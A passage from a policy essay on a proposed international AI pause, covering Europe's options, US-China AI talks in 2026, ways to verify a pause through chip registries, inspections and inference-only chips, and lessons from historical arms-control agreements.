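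| What happens for six months | Europe's distance from the United States | Europe's distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Only the United States pauses | 6 months behind | 5 months behind |
| The United States and China pause | 6 months behind | 1 month ahead |
| All three pause | 12 months behind | 5 months behind |
| Only Europe pauses | 18 months behind | 11 months behind |

If the United States paused alone, Europe would narrow the gap with it but not with China. The assumption of full speed is also optimistic for Europe. If Mistral has been falling behind, European research must be slower than American research. At two-thirds of the American speed, Europe would gain only four months during a six-month American pause, and would lose them within a year after the pause ended. A year-long pause starting in early 2027 would probably be over before the first gigafactory opened.

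A European company could download an open-weight Chinese model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and get close to the best Chinese AI without training a model itself. If the United States paused and Chinese models caught up with American ones, European companies would have more reason to do this. An American slowdown might therefore increase Chinese influence in Europe more than it helped European developers. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns that Europe should not count on companies to keep releasing open-weight models, and thinks Europe needs several providers of its own.

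### If the United States and China pause together

Whether a joint pause would let Europe catch up depends on what the agreement limited. If it banned models more capable than the current best, Europe could keep training until it reached that level, which would take 12 months at full speed. If it banned all large training runs, Europe would remain behind.

A limit on compute would fall in between. Suppose no developer could train a model with more compute than the largest run so far has used. A European developer with less efficient methods would reach that limit before it matched the best American model. It could still improve by finding better methods, if the agreement allowed such research.

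The United States and China would be unlikely to stop for a year while Europe stayed outside the pause, because Europe could in theory draw level with the United States in that time. Washington could also deny Europe the chips it needed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the United States and China to make sure that nobody else advances either. They would be the first members of the council in charge, and other states could join if they had "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". ASML would give the Netherlands, and through it the EU, a good claim to a seat. Britain's claim would rest more on its safety institute, which already has people who can test frontier models.

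A pause alone would not increase Europe's share of chips. If everyone kept installing chips in the present proportions, Europe would still have 5 percent at the end of the pause. A pause of three or four years would give the gigafactories time to open, but American companies would be adding chips as well.

Europe might gain more from using AI. If better models stopped arriving every few months, a German machine maker could redesign its production around one model without expecting that model to be out of date before the work was finished. Being a year late to a model matters less if its economic gains take ten years to arrive, as they did with the earlier technologies Ding studied.

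### If Europe slows down alone

A pause in Europe alone would barely slow progress at the frontier, because the leading AI companies are American and Chinese and would not lose any chips. Europe would fall another month behind for every month it paused, although it could later make up some of that by copying the leaders.

A European slowdown could matter if others followed, but there is little sign that they would. The Chinese release delays of 2023 did not slow American companies, even though Chinese companies accounted for much more of frontier AI development than European companies do now. The argument that a rival would win therefore applies more strongly to Europe than to the United States, since Europe would give up its own progress without making anyone safer.

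Rules that American companies must follow to sell in Europe can also affect what they do elsewhere. Once a developer has assessed a model's risks for the Commission, it may as well use the results everywhere. But it could also release the model in Europe late or not at all. That is easier when demand elsewhere exceeds the supply of computing power, as Amazon says it does now.

### Building, bargaining or pressing both giants to stop

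The June suspension strengthened the case of Europeans who want to compete. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, calls the computing power of the gigafactories "a strategic necessity for Europe". Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants an "Airbus moment", a reference to the aircraft maker that European countries built together to compete with Boeing.

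Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute disagrees, saying in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* that Europe won't be able to develop models like Mythos in competition with the United States. He would have Europe secure access to such models through contracts tied to investment in data centres, backed by credible threats over trade. Forethought also advises middle powers (influential states other than the United States and China) against building frontier models. It suggests they instead build factories, robots and chips, which powerful AI will need.

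Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for national AI strategies. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, considers full independence unattainable and prefers partnerships between countries with different strengths. Röttger's approach looks the most realistic for the next two or three years, because the gigafactories will not be ready. But a contract would not have helped in June, when the American government forbade Anthropic from serving its European customers even though the company wanted to. Only an agreement between governments could have kept the models available.

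The EU has been much quicker to write rules for AI than to build it. Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, argue that Europe's place will depend on the gap between its power to make rules and its material capacity. They point out that the Commission acknowledged in a July plan that companies outside the EU develop most frontier capabilities. Making rules and building capacity can support each other, since a regulator needs experts who understand the models. The Centre for Future Generations wants European governments to hire such experts at close to industry pay.

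A more radical idea is for middle powers to stop the race themselves. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (Amadori and colleagues, 2025) argues that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. Middle powers would then be left with the "Vassal's Wager", which is to side with one superpower and hope that it keeps control of its AI and respects their sovereignty after it wins.

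To avoid this, the same researchers propose a treaty against superintelligence that could start without either superpower. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with outsiders. Penalties would grow from export controls to a full embargo as a country's research became more dangerous, and in extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence. The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. The EU alone would fall short on both, with about 17 percent of output and 6 percent of population. Together with India, it would roughly meet both conditions.

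Outsiders could use sanctions to change the result of the earlier game without building any AI. With a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, a penalty above 2 was enough to protect a joint pause. A penalty above 3.2, the difference between 4.8 and 1.6, would make pausing the better choice for a state even if its rival raced.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht credits the proposal with being honest about what it would take, which he reads as including a threat to sabotage an ally's digital infrastructure. He sees no way an American government would let another country dictate its AI policy. Washington could also offer individual members access to its models in return for leaving the treaty, and after June they know what losing that access would be like. The proposal's designers accept that sanctions may fail if a superpower believes total victory is close, so they want the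 coalition to form early. But that is when the danger meant to hold it together will look least urgent to its members.

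## Whether a joint pause could be agreed, checked and enforced

If the United States and China both stopped training better models and kept their word, the American lead would stay roughly where it is. Opponents of a joint pause therefore have to argue that Beijing would refuse to join or would cheat. So far the two governments have talked about AI risks but not about a pause.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

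After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for reporting serious incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI. China's State Council announced both the next day but used the term "AI". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements.

Some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. But it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Michael Kratsios, who directs science policy at the White House, said the talks must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

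In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing AI and keeping people in control of it. He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that nobody has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

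Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI and not to let AI carry out major military actions by itself. Joe Biden and Xi had said something similar in 2024 about the decision to use nuclear weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the Shenzhen understanding does not appear in any written statement. In the Chinese state news agency's broader and vaguer version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

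Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. Monitoring would be difficult because an officer who approves every machine recommendation without reading it leaves the same record as one who thinks carefully about each.

Trump has spoken both for and against regulating AI. He said that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if rules would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports that, on the day of the meeting, he told other Pacific leaders he opposed anything "to control or stifle" the technology. Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue, but his department also helped write the November rule on rented chips,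 according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

The United States and China have not agreed to limit training runs, chips, research or releases, and neither has publicly offered to let the other inspect anything. They have agreed only to talk, to warn each other of incidents and, by Bessent's account, to keep people in charge of major military action. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

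### What inspectors would have to find

Verification means confirming what another party has done. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists claims about AI that states might want to confirm, including the properties of a training run, the results of safety tests and the amount of compute in use. For a pause, inspectors would mainly look for large training runs, undeclared chips and research that improves AI without needing much compute.

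Large training runs are the easiest to find. In the Nautilus interview *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, in a Texas data centre larger than Central Park. Idle chips also matter, because a state with enough of them in a secret place could start a run at any time.

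Research is the hardest to check because a better training method may fit in a few pages of notes. Developers can also get more out of an existing model by letting it reason for longer or attempt a task many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that a model trained below a legal compute limit could still perform at the frontier this way. For such reasons, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) concludes that governments might need the power to restrict how people run models as well as how they train them, and possibly research on algorithms too.

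### Registries, inspectors and whistleblowers

A chip registry would track every advanced AI chip from the factory to the data centre. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), this is feasible for new chips because so few companies can make them. Only three companies, for example, make the fast memory they need. A factory for frontier chips is too large and complex to build in secret today.

Finding the chips already sold would be harder. The computer scientist David Krueger claims that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 percent of them. Fithian attributes this to the long paper trail that companies leave when they declare expensive equipment to claim tax deductions. Krueger argues for an indefinite moratorium in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), so he has reason to be optimistic.

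That is convincing for an honest American company, but not for a smuggler or a front company like the one that supplied Huawei. China would have to declare its smuggled chips, which it might do only if Washington promised an amnesty. Even the missing 0.1 percent could matter, because if the world has 20 million advanced AI chips, that is 20,000 chips, enough to repeat Astra's training in about two years.

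Inspectors at data centres could count the chips and check what they were being used for. They would need to tell training apart from serving customers, ideally without seeing customers' data or a company's secrets. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a state might learn to deceive the monitoring equipment, or that its rival might suspect it of doing so. As a last resort, each side could switch off its chips and let the other's inspectors confirm it. That would be convincing but would end most of AI's economic benefit.

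A simpler proposal is to put inspectors inside the laboratories. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* calls this "Whole-Lab Inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would have broad access to frontier companies' buildings and could read their internal messages and work logs. They could find forbidden research that counting chips would miss, but they could not find an undeclared laboratory.

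The inspectors would also learn the companies' secrets. Anthropic, which accuses Chinese companies of copying its models, would have to let Chinese officials read its engineers' messages. Arms control has long had this problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control agreements are rare because the openness needed to check them can endanger a state. Inspectors from neutral countries might reduce the problem, though they could be spies too.

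Monitoring electricity would reveal less but could be done from outside. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, 100,000 chips use 150 megawatts, about as much as 125,000 American homes. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the shutdown campaigners at If Anyone Builds It, argues that states could find all the relevant sites by their power use. That is probably true for a run on Astra's scale, but 5,000 chips would use only 7.5 megawatts, no more than many factories do. Power use also doesn't reliably show whether chips are training a model or answering questions.

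Chips could also be designed to help enforce a pause. They might stop working unless their licence was renewed, or be unable to join large clusters. If someone diverted licensed chips to a forbidden country, the authorities could withhold the renewal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chips with built-in limits on clustering do not exist yet. Designing them would take years, and replacing the old chips would take longer. Developers are also learning to train models across distant sites, which makes limits on clustering less useful. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents, although frontier models are much larger.

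Whistleblowers could reveal a government's plans, which monitoring of chips and power use cannot do. A frontier project needs many engineers, and any of them could report it. But a Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a secret state project would risk being punished as a spy. An American would probably risk less and could go to a free press. Whistleblowing is therefore more likely to expose American cheating than Chinese cheating, so Washington could not rely on it much.

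### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of about ten years that would be built into the chips. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would instead make "inference-only" chips, which can only run existing models.

Running a model and training it require different operations. To answer a question, a chip combines the user's text with parameters that stay the same. To train the model, it must also work out how each parameter should change and store the new values. A chip with a model's parameters built permanently into its circuits cannot store new values, so it cannot train the model. A less restrictive design would allow the model to be replaced, but only with an approved one.

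Chips made for a single model already exist, but few companies want hardware that will be out of date in months. Three of the researchers note in their article in Mint that a pause would solve that problem. Governments would register and monitor the existing training chips, then phase them out as the single-model chips arrived. Some training chips might remain in internationally run "scientific preserves", for research that everyone could see.

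The main advantage is that breaking the pause would become physically harder over time. Companies could still sell AI, and a thief could not use stolen inference-only chips to build a better model. The design also addresses recursive self-improvement, because an AI system could not use these chips to train its successor.

The proposal has gaps, and its designers acknowledge several. Tools for checking that existing chips are not being used for training are still in development. Governments would need to count nearly all of those chips and strictly monitor factories. Today's leading developers might also become protected monopolists, because nobody could train a competing model.

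Inference-only chips could still help a state cheat. It could use them to run approved models that write training data or suggest better algorithms, then build on the results with a small number of hidden training chips. An honest state that had given up its own training chips would have little to respond with if it discovered the cheating. This is a good reason to keep some chips in the preserves, provided that no single state can seize them.

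China would have the most trouble accepting the factory controls, because it would have to stop making Huawei's training chips in the middle of a crash programme to become independent of American chips. A factory that can make inference-only chips can probably make training chips too, so foreign monitors would have to stay for as long as the pause lasted. China would also have some power to enforce the agreement, since it refines most of the world's rare earths, which the *Mint* article lists among the supplies that governments could control.

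The plan also assumes that both governments want to pause if each can be sure that the other will. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley and one of the plan's designers, says that political will may be the hardest part. Krueger promises a pause "without trusting China", which describes the checks fairly, but nobody has shown that Beijing would allow them.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2025 is stricter. It would limit the compute that developers can use in a training run, measured by the total number of calculations:

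- Runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations would be illegal.
- Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need monitoring.
- Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to register it and move it to a monitored site.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times as much compute as the treaty's limit would allow. People could keep using existing models considered safe, but companies could no longer train new ones on anything like the present scale.

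The rule on clusters is meant to make small violations harmless. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and training typically uses perhaps 40 percent of that, so sixteen chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ calculations. To finish sooner, a cheat would have to connect many more chips, and a larger cluster would be easier to find.

MIRI's treaty also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. A scientist who found a way to train models with much less compute might not be allowed to publish it. The ban would severely restrict science, and inspectors could not easily check whether people were obeying it. But without it, the limits on compute would gradually stop working as training methods improved.

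### How better algorithms wear out the limits

A limit on chips restricts what a party that cheats can build, but it becomes less effective as training methods improve, because the same chips can then produce a better model.

Suppose training Astra took 100,000 chips five months, or 500,000 chip-months, and a model dangerous enough to justify the pause would need 100 times as much compute with today's methods, or 50 million chip-months. A state with 20,000 hidden chips would need more than 200 years to train that model. But if better methods cut the required compute to a third every year, the same model would need 1/243 as much compute after five years, and the hidden chips could train it in about ten months.

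The table shows how many years of progress in algorithms it would take before a cheat could train that model within a year.

| Hidden chips | Methods improve 1.5 times a year | 3 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 19 years | 7 years | 3 years |
| 20,000 | 13 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| 200,000 | 7 years | 3 years | 1 year |

Finding 90% of 20,000 hidden chips would add about two years to the pause if methods improved by a factor of three each year. Slowing that improvement to a factor of 1.5 instead would add about eight years. With 20,000 hidden chips, a ten-year pause would be safe by this measure only if methods improved by a factor of no more than about 1.7 each year.

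Epoch AI puts the present rate at severalfold a year, possibly tenfold or more. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, because researchers test new methods on chips and companies would have less reason to pay for the tests. But nobody knows how much slower, and existing AI models could still help with the research. The hardwired pause could last a decade or more, according to its designers, depending partly on these gains. The table suggests that this condition matters a great deal.

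Governments could keep lowering the limit on training runs instead. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ calculations would have to fall to 10²² in a little over four years to have the same effect. Sixteen H100 chips can do that many calculations in under three weeks, so enforcing the treaty would mean policing ordinary university laboratories.

A pause that starts earlier gives more warning of cheating. The title of *AI breakout time* comes from the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme, in which breakout time meant how long Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb. Better AI models speed up the development of their successors, so a state that breaks a pause begun at a higher level of capability needs less time to reach a dangerous level.

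### How long a state has to respond

Catching a cheat helps only if there is still time to respond. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause in which the leader has stopped and the follower is six months behind. A follower that started cheating at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, but one that started two years into it would need only 5.7 months, because both sides keep installing chips during the pause.

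As the time to respond shrinks, each country has to spend more on monitoring to deter the other. In Gan's example, the agreement is worth its cost only while the countries have at least 6.9 months to respond, which is no longer the case after 18.9 months. The agreement could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but would not be worth starting if monitoring cost twice as much. Joint safety research would extend the agreement to 25.5 months, because both countries would gain more from cooperating.

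These dates are illustrative, since Gan chose the payoffs and took several other numbers from the AI Futures Project's guesses. He also assumes that the stock of compute doubles every six months. If it doubled once a year, the time to respond would shrink roughly half as fast. Still, the example is a useful warning about long pauses. One AI Futures Project plan has the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as the agreement lasts in Gan's main example.

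In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from breaking the pause would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Export controls that limit China's supply of chips could therefore make a joint pause easier to enforce, even though they make Beijing less willing to trust one.

Under the hardwired pause, factories would no longer add to the world's stock of training chips. That would largely stop the time to respond that Gan describes from shrinking, though better algorithms would still shorten it.

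If one state cheats, the obvious response is for the others to start training again. That threat deters a state only if it would rather keep the pause than return to the race. A milder response would be to cut off the cheating state's supply of chips. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, proposes barring countries from importing advanced chips unless an international agency has certified their AI rules. This would work well against a country that makes no chips of its own, moderately against China and hardly at all against the United States. No outside authority could force either power to comply, so the agreement would depend mainly on what each could do to the other.

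### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. They signed no treaty and allowed no inspections. Each side watched for the other's tests with its own instruments, which could detect large explosions in the atmosphere but might miss small ones underground.

Neither side is known to have carried out a full nuclear test in secret. American scientists did some experiments with extremely small nuclear yields, which their government did not count as tests. The Soviet Union ended the moratorium openly. It announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, and it tested a bomb on 1 September. By then the United States had declared itself free to resume, and France, which had never promised to stop, had carried out its own tests.

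The Soviet Union gained a head start by preparing in secret. It exploded more than 50 nuclear devices in about two months, including the most powerful bomb ever tested. The United States resumed testing underground within two weeks but did not begin a large series of atmospheric tests until April 1962. The delay did not give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except underground ones.

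A state that wanted to leave an AI pause could prepare in a similar way, by collecting training data, writing code and assembling a team, without necessarily breaking a ban on training runs. Inspectors would therefore need to look for preparations as well as runs, or the agreement would have to require enough notice of withdrawal for the other side to prepare too.

### The Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention

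The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its biological weapons programme, hiding much of it in a supposedly civilian research organisation that employed tens of thousands of people.

In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had breached the Biological Weapons Convention.

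The Soviet Union built the world's largest biological arsenal but got little obvious benefit from it. It could not use the secret weapons to threaten anyone without admitting it had them, and it already had nuclear weapons. Secret AI might be more useful, because a state could use it to write software, plan operations or break into networks without revealing what it had built.

This case is the most worrying for a ban on AI research. The secret lasted well over a decade, even with so many people involved. AI research, like biology, can be done in ordinary buildings, and much of it has legitimate uses. A large training run would be harder to hide than a germ laboratory, but a team improving algorithms would be easier to hide.

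### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships. Japan could have three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain each had. New battleships could not exceed 35,000 tons, and the countries mostly stopped building them for ten years. The treaty provided no inspectors, but governments had to tell each other about new ships, and naval attachés could often see shipyards.

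Japan and Italy cheated by building cruisers at least a tenth heavier than the treaty's 10,000-ton limit, which gave them somewhat better ships but did not change the balance of naval power. Countries competed more through the number of cruisers they built, which the treaty did not limit. If an AI pause limited only training, the United States and China might similarly compete to run existing models on the most chips.

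The treaty lasted as long as it did partly because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. The nearest equivalent in AI is an undeclared data centre with 100,000 chips, but nothing in naval arms control corresponds to a new algorithm.

The treaty ended more because of status than because of secret shipbuilding. Many Japanese officers resented Japan's smaller ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave. It started building the *Yamato*, almost twice the old weight limit, in 1937, after the treaty had expired. A joint pause that fixed the present gap would also require China to accept second place, and China might keep to every term and still leave at the first opportunity.
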